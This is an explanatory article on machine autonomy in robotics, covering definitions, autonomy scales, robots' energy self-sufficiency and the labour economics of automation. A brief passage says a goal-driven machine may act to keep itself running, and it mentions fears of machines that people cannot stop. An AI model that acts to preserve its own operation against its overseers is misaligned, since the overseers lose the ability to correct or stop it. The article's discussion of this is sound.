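# Machine autonomy as a goal of robotics: why designers pursue it and why it worries people

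## What autonomy means for a machine

Machine autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task using what it senses, without a person stepping in. Roboticists have worked towards it since the late 1940s, when W. Grey Walter built two small robots that moved towards light. Vacuum cleaners, space probes and cars now have it to very different degrees. Designers and employers want more of it, while other people fear it for reasons that range from lost wages to machines that nobody can stop. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "autonomy" can refer to several kinds of freedom.

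A warehouse carrier is a low wheeled platform that drives under a rack of shelves, lifts it and takes it to a worker who picks out the goods. It depends on people in at least five ways. Someone has to tell it which rack to fetch, either directly or through the warehouse software. Someone may have to steer it. If it halts at a burst carton in the aisle, someone has to clear the floor. Someone must charge its battery or install a charger it can reach. Sooner or later a wheel wears out or a wire comes loose, and a technician has to repair it. IEEE's *Advancing Autonomous Robot Development and Adoption Through Standards*, an article from the engineers' professional association, treats a broken part inside a robot and debris in its path as the same sort of problem, since either can end the mission. An intervention is any moment when a person must act for the task to continue, whether by steering,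 resetting, recharging or repairing.

A machine can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. A welding arm in a car plant may run all night unattended, but it must stay plugged in. A camera drone carries its own battery and can cross a valley, but a pilot may steer it from take-off to landing. Asking which is more autonomous makes little sense without specifying what they are meant to be independent of. Energy autonomy, a machine's ability to obtain and manage its own energy without a person or a permanent cable, is separate from its ability to work unsteered and involves separate engineering work on batteries and chargers.

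### A definition that needs a task and a place

The usual technical definition comes from *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out its "intended tasks" based on its "current state and sensing", "without human intervention". The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the same wording. ISO closed voting on the draft on 1 May 2026.

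In this definition, "intended" means that the people who build or deploy the machine choose its purpose. "Current state and sensing" means that its behaviour must depend on what is going on in and around it. "Without human intervention" is vaguer than it looks, because the definition leaves open whether a person who swaps a battery or a wheel has intervened in the task.

ISO also makes "a degree of autonomy" part of what a robot is, so a manipulator that a person operates remotely counts only as a "robotic device". The boundary is less clear for industrial robots. Under ISO's entry, an industrial robot must be an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm, and many such arms repeat a fixed sequence of motions. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, puts an arm of this kind at level zero on a six-level scale because it carries on when a part is missing or out of line and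 may fail the task. ISO's definition can just about cover such an arm if it senses its own joint angles. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) makes a sharper distinction. Automated equipment follows rigid rules and leaves everything outside them to an operator, while an autonomous system can form several courses of action and select one to pursue objectives that people have set. By that test, a welding arm that runs unattended all night is automated but hardly autonomous.

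Autonomy also depends on the task and the setting. Under ISO's note to the definition, engineers judge a machine's degree of autonomy for a particular application, by the quality of its decision-making and its independence from people. The carrier works in a building with flat floors, known aisles, racks of a standard height and perhaps a fence that keeps people out. With the same software, it would need help every few metres on a wet pavement among prams and dogs. A company can therefore increase a robot's autonomy by rearranging the building it works in.

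Some researchers find this too generous. Ezenkwu and Starkey (2019), in *Machine autonomy*, report that the US standards institute NIST ties full autonomy to a defined scope, and that Harbers and colleagues count robots that vacuum floors or drive on motorways as completely autonomous. Ezenkwu and Starkey object that a truly autonomous system, given suitable sensors and motors, would learn to cope in an unknown domain without any change to its algorithm. They also cite Bradshaw and colleagues' argument that full autonomy does not exist because no entity can perform every task in every circumstance, which they concede is true of people too. Ezenkwu and Starkey's standard is a reasonable research goal, but it would make nearly every working robot non-autonomous and leave no way to compare them. The scoped meaning is more useful for judging how much human labour or attention a robot needs, provided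 that whoever calls a robot "fully autonomous" names the job and the place.

*Autonomy*, a chapter of a survey of human–robot interaction, describes "neglect tolerance", the length of time people can leave a robot alone. By this rough measure, a carrier that runs for a whole shift between interventions is more autonomous than one that calls for help every ten minutes. The measure's obvious weakness is that a machine doing something very simple can score well.

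### From teleoperation to full autonomy

Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's movements from a distance, is at one end of the range. ISO's draft gives bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery as examples. A semi-autonomous machine does part of the task alone and relies on a person for the rest, or for approval or rescue. ISO's draft uses "semi-autonomous" more narrowly, for a mode in which the program and the person determine the motion at the same time and either can override the other. For example, the person may correct the steering, or the program may brake before a collision. A carrier that drives alone all morning and then hands control to a remote worker when an aisle is blocked doesn't meet this narrower definition, because machine and person take turns. The contrast between sharing control and trading it has its own literature in driving research. *Shared control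 versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) treats it as a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

Under supervisory control, a person sets the goals and watches while the machine carries out the steps. One supervisor may then watch several carriers, which accounts for much of the saving in labour. A machine that is fully autonomous for a stated task needs nobody to watch it, but the task still comes from outside the machine. ISO's draft describes an autonomous mode in which the robot accomplishes its "assigned mission" without direct human intervention, and gives the example of a service robot waiting for a command.

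The best-known scale of machine autonomy is the engineer Tom Sheridan's, which *Autonomy* sets out in ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. This is a larger step than it seems, because a distracted supervisor's failure to respond no longer stops the machine. From level 7 the computer acts first and may report afterward. It always reports at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

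Sheridan's top level combines needing no intervention with allowing none. These are different, because a carrier could go for a year without help and still have a working stop button. Mirsky separates them. At her level 3, a machine works alone in some conditions and hands control back when it meets something it cannot handle, like a surgical robot that sutures a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4, the machine is fully and continuously autonomous, but a person can still override it. Her example is a warehouse robot that manages stock inside a fenced site while supervisors can redirect it. Human oversight ends only at level 5.

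### Four functions instead of one score

A single autonomy score for a whole robot hides how much its autonomy varies between subtasks. *Autonomy* reports Miller and Parasuraman's view that autonomy scales suit individual subtasks better than a whole job, and that a score for the whole job is an average. The most influential breakdown comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides what a person or a machine does into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, and the model is meant to help them decide which to automate and how far.

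Suppose the carrier meets something in the aisle that its software cannot identify, and a worker at a screen has to clear it to proceed. The four functions then divide up like this:

| Function | In the carrier | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Wheel sensors measure the distance travelled; a camera and a scanner cover the aisle ahead | Machine |
| Analysing it | Software works out the carrier's position and detects an object | Machine, except that a person identifies the object |
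| Deciding | Software picks the route; the worker chooses whether to drive on, wait or send someone | Machine for the route, person for the exception |
| Acting | Motors drive, brake and lift | Machine |

When a drone's software spots power lines and warns the pilot, gathering information and much of the analysis are automatic, but the pilot still decides on a path and flies it by hand. The drone and the carrier might score similarly on a one-number scale, but the people involved have very different jobs. The pilot needs quick hands and constant attention, while the warehouse worker needs enough context to answer a question that arrives without warning. As Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Someone who used to push a trolley now answers queries from carriers and walks out to the ones that are stuck.

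The model has a gap, at least for robots, because all four functions concern control of the task. A carrier could be automatic in every one of them and still be stopped by a flat battery or a seized wheel. Ezenkwu and Starkey come closer to addressing this problem when they list "self-recovery" among the more advanced attributes of autonomy. They reason that there is little point in sending a robot into a place too hazardous for people if a technician has to follow it in. But they mostly mean software that diagnoses a failure and reconfigures itself. Replacing a worn bearing takes a different skill, and usually some other machine or person has to do it.

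The robot runs these functions in a repeating cycle called sense-plan-act. The carrier's sensors take readings, its software updates an estimate of where it is and what surrounds it, a planner computes a route, and the motors follow that route for a moment. In the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks, Ronald Arkin and others instead built robots from small modules that link sensors directly to actions, sometimes with no internal map. According to *Autonomy*, many researchers now put planning on top of such reactive modules, so that a carrier could brake for an obstacle immediately and then work out a detour.

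### Intelligence, and choosing one's own ends

Autonomy doesn't require much intelligence. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, point out that a robotic vacuum cleaner is autonomous because it replaces the owner's direction about when and where to clean, not because it vacuums. A modest program can do that. Conversely, a program can play chess better than any person and still make no move until somebody starts a game. Ezenkwu and Starkey make learning a condition of autonomy, but they add that many systems that learn are not autonomous. People probably treat intelligence and autonomy as one quality because more intelligence often lets a robot handle more surprises, so it needs fewer rescues.

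The philosophical sense of the word causes more trouble. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the Greek for giving oneself the law, and describes it as the ability to decide the goal of one's own action. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. Procedural accounts require only that people act on desires they want to have, whatever those desires are. Substantive accounts also require the right values, and Kant's version requires acting from universal moral principle instead of desire. Relational accounts place a person's autonomy within their dependence on others. In engineering, by contrast, Adewumi and colleagues take autonomy to involve only the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. Baker and colleagues say people expect an autonomous machine to run with little human help "for the purpose of doing some work for humans",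 which is nearly the opposite of giving oneself the law.

The carrier picks its route, and a well-designed one will stop work to recharge, but it doesn't decide whether to move racks. A three-level scheme by Zeigler, which Adewumi and colleagues adopt, separates choosing how to meet an objective from choosing the objective itself: a system at the lowest level achieves objectives that people have set, one at the middle level also adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the highest develops its own objectives. When Adewumi and colleagues argue that AI must not be "fully autonomous", they mean the highest level without responsible human oversight. A warehouse manager who announces a fully autonomous fleet doesn't mean that the robots set their own objectives. A reader who misses the difference could think that the manager is reckless or that the researchers oppose even robot vacuum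 cleaners.

The confusion can also make people too confident that a machine with no ends of its own can never work against its operators. Baker and colleagues list "survival" among the basic functions of every autonomy system, on the grounds that a system that has stopped operating cannot achieve its goals. This is ordinary good design for a spacecraft, but it also means that a machine with no philosophical autonomy can act to keep itself running purely because it has a job to finish. Whether that could ever become dangerous depends on what else the machine can do and on who can still stop it.

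Four groups take different positions on machine autonomy. Designers and employers want robots that need fewer interventions, because such robots produce more with less labour and can work where people cannot. A second group accepts capable machines but insists that a person must keep the knowledge and authority to intervene. Advocates for workers worry about autonomy that works as its makers promise, because the labour it saves gives workers income and bargaining power. The last group fears a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a machine or a system of machines.

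## How a robot is freed from a fixed power source

The simplest way to power a robot is to plug it in. This suits a welding arm bolted to one spot, which never has to interrupt its work to collect energy. If the robot has to travel, though, the cable limits its range and snags on corners. Some researchers have avoided both cable and battery by electrifying the floor, so that a small robot draws current as it drives, though it can't go beyond the electrified area. Wawerla's 2010 thesis on self-sufficient robots puts these machines in the same class as the plugged-in arm, since both get their energy where they work.

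A battery frees a robot from its power cable, but someone then has to recharge it. Suppose a mobile robot of roughly human size carries a 2 kWh battery, uses only 80% of its capacity to spare the cells, draws 400 W on average, and takes an hour to recharge. The usable 1.6 kWh would last four hours, so the robot would go through 4.8 cycles of work and charging a day. A fleet of 50 would need people to step in and plug in a robot 240 times a day, even if the robots never needed steering.

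### Finding the charger

Mobile robots have been able to recharge themselves for almost as long as they have existed. Grey Walter gave his light-seeking machines of the late 1940s, which he called tortoises, a hutch with a lamp and a charger inside. With a full battery, a tortoise veered away from bright light. As the battery ran down, the circuit's response changed and the lamp drew the tortoise into the hutch to recharge. In the early 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a machine nicknamed the Beast, which wandered the corridors and plugged itself into wall outlets when its batteries ran low.

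A modern docking robot works in much the same way. It estimates its remaining charge, stops its task at some threshold, drives to the station, lines up the contacts and waits while the battery charges. To decide when to return, some of the robots Wawerla describes monitor battery voltage, some use a fixed working time, and others add up the current flowing in and out of the battery. A timer is the easiest to build, but it doesn't account for heavy loads, which drain the battery faster.

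A robot can connect to a purpose-built dock fairly easily because the designer controls both halves of the connection. An ordinary outlet is harder to use because it may be behind a closed door, and the robot has to push a plug into it accurately. In 2009, the PR2, a robot from the Silicon Valley robotics company Willow Garage, could open doors, find electrical outlets and plug itself in to recharge, so it could in principle work in a building that nobody had equipped for robots.

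This ability also made people uneasy. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), an article about computer scientists debating limits on their own research, opened with the self-charging robot, ahead of unstoppable computer viruses and Predator drones. The caption under its photograph read "Servant now, master later?" Self-charging gives a robot less independence than the caption suggests, because the robot cannot control whether the socket has power.

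### When to leave work for energy

A robot that can charge itself needs a rule for when to do it. *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997) describes such a robot's behaviour as a "basic cycle" of work, finding fuel and refuelling. The simplest version tracks the robot's energy and the money it earns for its owner. The robot earns money and uses energy while it works. While it looks for fuel, it keeps using energy but earns nothing. Refuelling restores its energy, and reduces the money if the robot has to pay for its power. The robot can keep going as long as its energy never reaches zero during a cycle and doesn't drift towards zero over many cycles. Wawerla points out that the scheme leaves out the trip from the charger back to work, which also takes time and energy.

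To decide between working and refuelling, McFarland and Spier's robots multiplied two numbers for each option. The "deficit" measures how much the robot lacks something. The "cue" measures how strongly its sensors indicate that the thing is available. The robot keeps working as long as

work cue × work deficit > energy cue × energy deficit

and goes for energy when the right-hand side is larger. To take invented numbers, suppose the left side is 0.4, the energy deficit is 0.6 and a distant charger gives a cue of 0.3. The right side is 0.18, so the robot works on. If its route then passes close to the charger and the cue rises to 0.8, the right side becomes 0.48 and the robot tops up early, much as a foraging animal eats what it happens to come across.

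The rule fails when no charger is in view. The energy cue is then zero, so the product is zero however empty the battery is, and the robot keeps working until its battery runs out. Spier fixed this with an "ambient cue", a small value that represents the assumption that a charger exists somewhere.

McFarland and Spier tested the rule on real robots of a type that Luc Steels had built in Brussels. Steels's robots recharged at a station under a blue light, in an arena with a fixed supply of power. Boxes with lamps on top drained the same supply, and a robot could temporarily cut a box's consumption by bumping into it, which left more electricity for the robots. In later simulations, Spier and McFarland compared the rule with four alternatives and found that only one beat it, and only in one kind of environment. Wawerla notes that going to the nearest resource also did remarkably well in the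 same results.

Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, object that a rule of this kind reacts only to the present moment and so does not account for travel between work and charger. They also criticise the usual engineering practice of returning at a fixed battery level and always charging fully. Their own model assumes that work is worth less the later it gets done, and they use it to determine how far the robot should run its battery down and how much it should then recharge.

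Because work loses value when it is delayed, the robot should usually keep working until it has just enough energy to reach the charger. For the 400 W robot with a charger five minutes away, that is about 33 Wh, or 2% of its usable charge. A sensible designer would add a margin for a blocked aisle or a queue at the dock. The other rational choice is never to return, as in an urgent rescue, where the robot may do more good by using the energy for the return trip to keep searching.

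Wawerla and Vaughan say that a robot's owner wants work out of it and doesn't care how long it lasts, which they call a key difference between robots and animals. The robot in their model recharges only because doing so lets it do more work. With different numbers, it would run its battery flat based on the same calculation.

The answer to how much to charge is less obvious. Suppose the robot has to do a job once, its battery fills *k* times as fast as work drains it, and the value of the work decays at a rate λ. Wawerla and Vaughan's solution can be rearranged to give the best length of time to work:

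working time = ln(1 + *k*) / λ

The example robot gets four hours of work from one hour of charging, so *k* is 4. If the work loses half its value every hour, λ is about 0.69 per hour and the best working time is 2.3 hours. Ignoring travel, the robot should charge for 35 minutes and leave. Because it starts sooner, it produces about 14% more value than if it charged for a full hour.

For a job that repeats indefinitely, they found no such formula and suggest that the robot compare all the possible charging times, which took fewer than 3,000 calculations for their small test robot. Whether a partial charge is better depends on how urgent the work is. Moving racks in a warehouse is worth about the same if it happens an hour later, so a robot doing that job would generally do better with a full charge, which gives it more hours of work for each trip to the dock.

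### Swapping the battery instead

An expensive robot sits idle while it charges. In July 2025 UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots, announced that its Walker S2 could replace its own battery. The robot returns to a station, removes the spent battery with its two arms and inserts a charged one. According to MixNews, a Latvian news site, the robot carries two batteries, so one powers it while it changes the other. UBTECH says that the swap takes no more than three minutes and that the robot can choose between swapping and charging based on the priority of its tasks. EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025) also reports the company's claim that this lets the robot operate around the clock.

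The example robot runs for four hours on a full battery. If it then charges for an hour, it works 80% of the time, or 19.2 hours a day. If it instead swaps the battery in three minutes, it works almost 99% of the time, or 23.7 hours a day. If the station is five minutes away, the robot spends ten minutes of each four-hour run walking there and back, and those figures fall to about 77% and 95% of the time. Swapping still adds more than four hours of work a day.

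Swapping batteries at a station lets the robot work while its spent battery charges for an hour, but it doesn't reduce the energy the robot needs. Somebody has to buy the spare batteries and the station, and connect the station to the mains. At 400 W the robot uses about 9.5 kWh a day, all of it through that connection.

These percentages are upper limits, because they assume that only the battery ever stops the robot. They also depend on the guess of 400 W, which measurements from working humanoids could test. Good measurements are scarce, though, and much of the evidence on the 2025 and 2026 machines comes from demonstrations and makers' claims. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, accepts that battery swapping lets the Walker S2 run almost continuously, but describes UBTECH's partnerships with big technology companies as pilots and concept tests.

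Jacobs is more doubtful in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. She writes that the demonstration robots can swap their batteries, but that continuous operation in a real factory will require stronger power management and more durable joints. She also reports that a person still has to change the robot's hands or tools between some tasks, so a robot that can swap its own battery may still have to wait for help. In September 2026, after UBTECH opened a factory designed to build more than 10,000 robots a year, MixNews still listed the length of a useful shift among the things buyers would have to find out. The three-minute battery swap is believable, but the claim that the robots can work 24 hours a day is still unproven.

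### Living on sunlight

A solar panel also removes the need for a charging station, but it supplies little power. Full sun delivers about 1,000 W per square metre, so half a square metre of panel that converts 20% of the light into electricity produces about 100 W. If the example robot carries this panel at a site that gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, it collects about 0.5 kWh a day, enough for 1.25 hours of work.

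| Arrangement | Hours of work per day, before travel | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Battery that a person charges | Up to 19.2 | A charger, electricity and a visit every cycle |
| Self-docking | 19.2 | A dock and electricity |
| Self-swapping | 23.7 | A station, spare batteries and electricity |
| Solar panel on the robot | 1.25 | The panel |

To run around the clock on sunlight, the robot would need nearly ten square metres of panel, too much to carry easily through a doorway. Otherwise it would have to run on an average of about 21 W. Solar power therefore suits machines that are light or slow, or that can wait to recharge.

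A solar-powered robot may have to plan its route around the sun. The experimental rover Hyperion had panels fixed at an angle, so the amount of light they caught depended on which way it drove. It used a detailed elevation map and a model of the sun's motion to predict how much light would fall on the panels at each place and time, then planned an energy-efficient path. During the Arctic summer, when the sun doesn't set, it covered 9.1 km in 24 hours, an average of about 10 cm a second.

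NASA's solar-powered Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity ran much longer without anyone supplying energy. Wawerla calls them self-sufficient by design but says they were "merely remote-controlled" by engineers on Earth. This is a little unfair, because the rovers could pick a safe path around rocks on their own, but people did plan their activities. They were almost the reverse of a warehouse carrier, which can work for hours without instructions from a person but depends on a building full of equipment for power.

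### Digesting fuel

Solar power is no use in a sewer or in the dark, so roboticists in Bristol tried to build robots that could run on food. Their first attempt, in 2000, was SlugBot, which was meant to hunt garden slugs and turn them into methane for a fuel cell. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, its arm could find and catch the slugs, but its power system could never have generated enough energy for the robot to work by itself.

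The group then turned to microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria produce electricity as they break down food. The bacteria live in a chamber without oxygen and pass electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through the robot's circuit to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen from the air and hydrogen ions that have crossed a membrane, forming water. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes a small wheeled robot called EcoBot-II that carried eight of these cells, with one dead fly in each.

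A cell produced about 20 millionths of a watt on average, far too little to turn a motor. EcoBot-II therefore stored the charge in capacitors until it had enough for each short burst of activity, when it moved towards a light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. In its long trials it ran for 11 days on average and made about 150 moves, or one every hour and three-quarters, covering 2 metres in all. The paper's conclusion gives a much faster rate of about 2 cm every 14 minutes for 12 days, but that would add up to nearly 25 metres, which doesn't fit the results in the same paper.

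EcoBot-II got 9.5 joules of useful energy from its eight flies, about 1.4% of what they contained. The 400 W robot would use that up in a fortieth of a second. At the same efficiency, the 400 W robot would need nearly five million flies for each four-hour charge. Fly-fed cells with air electrodes reached an efficiency of about 22% at best in the laboratory, and even at that efficiency the robot would need around 300,000 flies per charge.

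To pass Melhuish and colleagues' demanding test for energy autonomy, a robot must take its energy from its surroundings and do work that needs more energy in total than it had at the start. EcoBot-II doesn't pass. People fed it flies once, at the beginning of each long trial, and it ran until that energy was gone, as it would have with a battery. People also moistened the electrodes by hand every day for about the first five days and topped up the cells with rainwater. The researchers acknowledged that the robot could not yet catch food or get rid of its waste. They had shown that raw food could power a robot, whereas earlier robots of this kind had needed refined sugar and chemicals that ran out.

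Its successor came closer. *EcoBot-III*, by Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, describes a robot with an artificial digestive system, designed to collect its own food and water. The robot ran unaided for up to seven days and emptied its gut every 24 hours, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010). But it moved very slowly and extracted only 1% of the energy in its food, which was partly treated sewage that people had put in a dispenser in its enclosure.

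EATR, the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, was a project for the US military research agency DARPA to power a robot by burning plant matter, which releases more of its energy than bacteria can. When the plan became public in 2009, it caused so much alarm about machines that might eat people that the companies behind it announced that the robot would run only on plant matter. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* pointed out that the companies still had to work out how the robot would tell plants from animals, pick up its fuel and load it into the combustion chamber.

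A docking robot does better than EcoBot-II on Melhuish and colleagues' test if its surroundings can include a charger. It can do far more work than its first charge would allow, but only because people have put usable energy within its reach. Most mobile robots that are freed from a fixed power source depend instead on a charging station that people build and supply. This helps their owners a good deal, since nobody has to visit each robot every few hours. But if the building lost electricity, a fleet of the example robots would stop within about four hours, however well each of them could find its dock.

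## The designers' case: more output for less labour

Designers and employers want autonomy mainly because it reduces the wage bill. If somebody has to steer a self-charging robot or watch it for the whole shift, its owner still has to pay that person. Designers and employers also want steadier quality, and machines that can do dangerous work, take jobs that nobody wants and operate in places too far away for remote steering. These aims don't all require the same amount of autonomy.

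### The Unimate and the operator's wage

The first industrial robot to work in a factory was a Unimate, a 4,000-pound jointed arm that General Motors installed in New Jersey in 1961 to unload a die-casting press. George Devol had invented the arm, and Joseph Engelberger ran Unimation, the company that built it. Assembly Magazine reports that it cost $25,000, took about an hour to program, and dropped red-hot door handles and gearshift knobs into cooling liquid. Once a person had taught it the movements, nobody had to guide it. According to Robohub's *Industrial robotics pioneer Joe Engelberger turns 90*, the first Unimate ran for 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of single shifts, before it went on display in a museum.

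Engelberger (1980), in *Robot use in manufacturing*, the opening chapter of a handbook for managers, argued that factories had unintentionally prepared the way for robots. To hire unskilled people, manufacturers had broken the work into short sequences that an operator repeated all day: pick up a part, load the machine, work the controls, unload, stack. These jobs were simple enough for a robot arm that could neither see nor feel, provided that each part arrived in the same position. The arm also wouldn't tire, or stop for meals or at the end of a shift. He added that it wouldn't strike, since "there is no labor organization for robots", a remark that advocates for workers have good reason to notice.

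He backed the argument with a payback calculation, which gives the number of years a robot takes to earn back its price:

payback time = cost of robot / (yearly wages saved − yearly maintenance)

In Engelberger's example, a robot costs $55,000 with its accessories and $3,000 a year to maintain, and it replaces an operator who costs $24,000 a year. It pays for itself in 2.62 years. If it also replaces the operator on a second shift, the savings in wages double while maintenance rises only to $5,000 a year, and the payback time falls to 1.28 years. Accountants normally wanted a payback time of less than three years, and Engelberger expected a robot to last at least eight.

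The result depends on removing the operator completely. If the same robot needed somebody on the same wage to watch it throughout a single shift, the owner would save nothing on wages, pay $3,000 a year for maintenance and never recover the robot's price. If one person could watch four robots, the payback time would be 3.7 years. One person would have to watch nine robots to reduce it to three years.

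Rising wages helped Engelberger's case as much as better robots did. He reported that a semi-skilled American factory worker cost about $6,000 a year in the early 1960s, and that a car worker cost $30,000 by 1979. At the earlier wage, a $25,000 Unimate that replaced one worker would have taken more than four years to pay for itself, even with free maintenance. Unimation didn't make a profit until 1975. *Robots in modern industry* (1981), a survey in an aerospace magazine, put the cost of an hour of robot labour at between $4.00 and $4.60 from 1960 onward, while the cost of an hour of human labour rose from less than $4 to nearly $17. On those figures, the robot went from costing slightly more than the worker to costing about a quarter as much.

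### Reasons besides the wage

*Human Factors and Robotics* (Parsons and Kearsley, 1981), a paper written under a US Army contract, gives five reasons to choose a robot over a person. A robot may do work that people can't do, shouldn't have to do, or aren't available to do, or it may do the same work better or more cheaply. The paper also lists a sixth criterion, which counts against the robot when it can't do the job.

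Running a robot for longer hours lowers its hourly cost by spreading its price over more work. If Engelberger's $55,000 robot lasts eight years and a shift amounts to 2,000 hours a year, each hour of work costs $4.94 on one shift and $2.97 on two, ignoring interest. UBTECH claims that its battery-swapping humanoid can work around the clock, which appeals to buyers for the same reason. But the owner benefits from the second shift only if the robot can work unattended or the owner can find people willing to supervise it at night.

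Engelberger also promoted robots as a way to improve quality. A tired or ill operator may turn out a run of bad parts before an inspector notices, whereas a robot repeats the same cycle for hours. He reported that customers had cut their scrap and that one got 25% more use out of its machines. He was selling robots and describing satisfied buyers, but the mechanism is plausible, and Parsons and Kearsley also credit robots with very uniform spray painting. The same steadiness can be a weakness when some of the parts supplied are defective. Parsons and Kearsley quote an assembly specialist, Boothroyd, who observed that a worker throws away a defective part and carries on, while an automatic machine may jam and stop production until somebody clears it.

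The most attractive argument for robots is that they can do dangerous work. Die casting exposes people to heat, fumes and molten metal, and spray painting exposes them to flammable, toxic solvents. A profile in Assembly Magazine describes Engelberger as wanting to spare people "dirty, dull and dangerous" tasks. Danger alone, though, is a reason to move people away from the work, and teleoperation can do that. For example, an operator can steer a bomb-disposal robot from behind a wall. Autonomy is more useful when the work is also dull, because steering a paint sprayer all day from the next room would be safer than holding it but almost as tedious.

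Some employers turn to robots because they can't find or keep staff. Moravec (2003), in *robotics*, an encyclopaedia article, says the prospect of an ageing population and a shortage of workers led Japanese manufacturers to experiment with advanced automation before it gave a clear return. He says high labour costs had a similar effect in Europe. Carlisle (2017), in *Pick and Place for Profit*, an article hosted on a robot maker's website, points to turnover, which averaged 16% in American manufacturing in 2016 and 20 to 30% a year at overseas contract manufacturers. Employers have to train a replacement for each worker who leaves.

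The makers of humanoid robots now aim at much the same jobs. Sacra's *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics*, an investor research report, describes the companies that sell to businesses as concentrating on assembly lines and moving materials. One of them, Agility Robotics, supplies its humanoid Digit to a South Carolina car-parts factory owned by the German company Schaeffler. Digit carries bins of newly made parts there, and the employee who used to carry them became a supervisor.

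Distance is a different kind of reason to make robots autonomous. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a driver on Earth would see a rock only after the rover had hit it. To avoid this, the rover could stop and wait for instructions. But with a 20-minute round trip, a rover that could go only three metres between instructions would cover at most nine metres an hour, however many engineers were available to steer it. Moravec mentions research meant to let a Mars rover travel "a few meters safely between interventions from Earth". Robots in deep water or underground have a related problem, because radio doesn't carry well through seawater or rock. In such places autonomy saves the machine's time more than the operator's wages, and a mission may still employ a large team on the ground.

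### How many robots one person can supervise

In a factory or warehouse, where people can steer the robots, the important quantity is how much human attention each robot needs. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, describe robots as giving "leverage" to a user's attention. Fan-out is their term for the number of robots one person can operate at once.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs, on average, to get it working at its best again. For identical robots that work independently,

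fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Suppose each robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of help. The supervisor helps the first robot from minute 0 to minute 3, the second until minute 6, the third until minute 9 and the fourth until minute 12. By then the first robot has run alone for nine minutes and needs help again. The supervisor can help three other robots during the first one's neglect time, and the "+ 1" counts the first robot itself, so the fan-out is four and each robot takes up a quarter of the supervisor's time.

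In a mixed fleet, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. If one of the four robots could run alone for only five minutes, it would stop while the supervisor was still busy with the other three.

Designers can raise fan-out by improving the robot or by making it easier to help. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises fan-out from four to seven, and so does halving the interaction time to 90 seconds. A better camera view or a clearer question on the supervisor's screen can therefore raise fan-out as much as a more capable robot can. Sometimes the two aims conflict. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons for itself and runs for a long time, but takes instructions only as statements in formal logic. Writing the instructions could take more time than the robot's independence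 saves.

A fan-out of four is an upper limit. The supervisor in the example is always busy, so if two robots need help at once, one stands idle. For the supervisor to be busy only three-quarters of the time, each of the four robots would have to run alone for 13 minutes instead of nine. Crandall and colleagues also note that a person needs a little time to work out what a robot has been doing, and the robot's performance may keep falling during that time. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing.

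The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on trust. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can run by itself from the time its supervisor thinks it can. They tested this model in a study with people and found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could manage. In the example, a nervous supervisor who checked each robot after six minutes would manage only three robots instead of the four the machines could have supported.

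### What an hour of robot work costs

An employer who is choosing between a robot and a worker needs to compare the cost of the same amount of work. For a robot that shares a supervisor, the cost of producing what a person produces in an hour is

cost per human-equivalent hour = (machine cost + supervisor's wage / robots per supervisor) / relative speed

Machine cost and wage are hourly. Relative speed is the robot's output as a fraction of a person's over the same period, including any time the robot spends waiting for help. Dividing by relative speed matters because a robot that works at half speed takes two hours to do one hour of human work, and the employer pays for the machine and its share of the supervisor's wage for both hours.

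Suppose, for illustration, that a worker costs $25 an hour and a supervisor costs $30. A robot that could replace the worker costs $5 an hour to own and run, but works at half a person's speed. If each interaction with the supervisor takes three minutes, the fan-out equation gives how long each robot must run alone.

| Robots per supervisor | Minutes alone for each 3 minutes of attention | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
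|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $70 |
| 4 | 9 | $25 |
| 10 | 27 | $16 |
| 30 | 87 | $12 |
| No supervisor | No limit | $10 |

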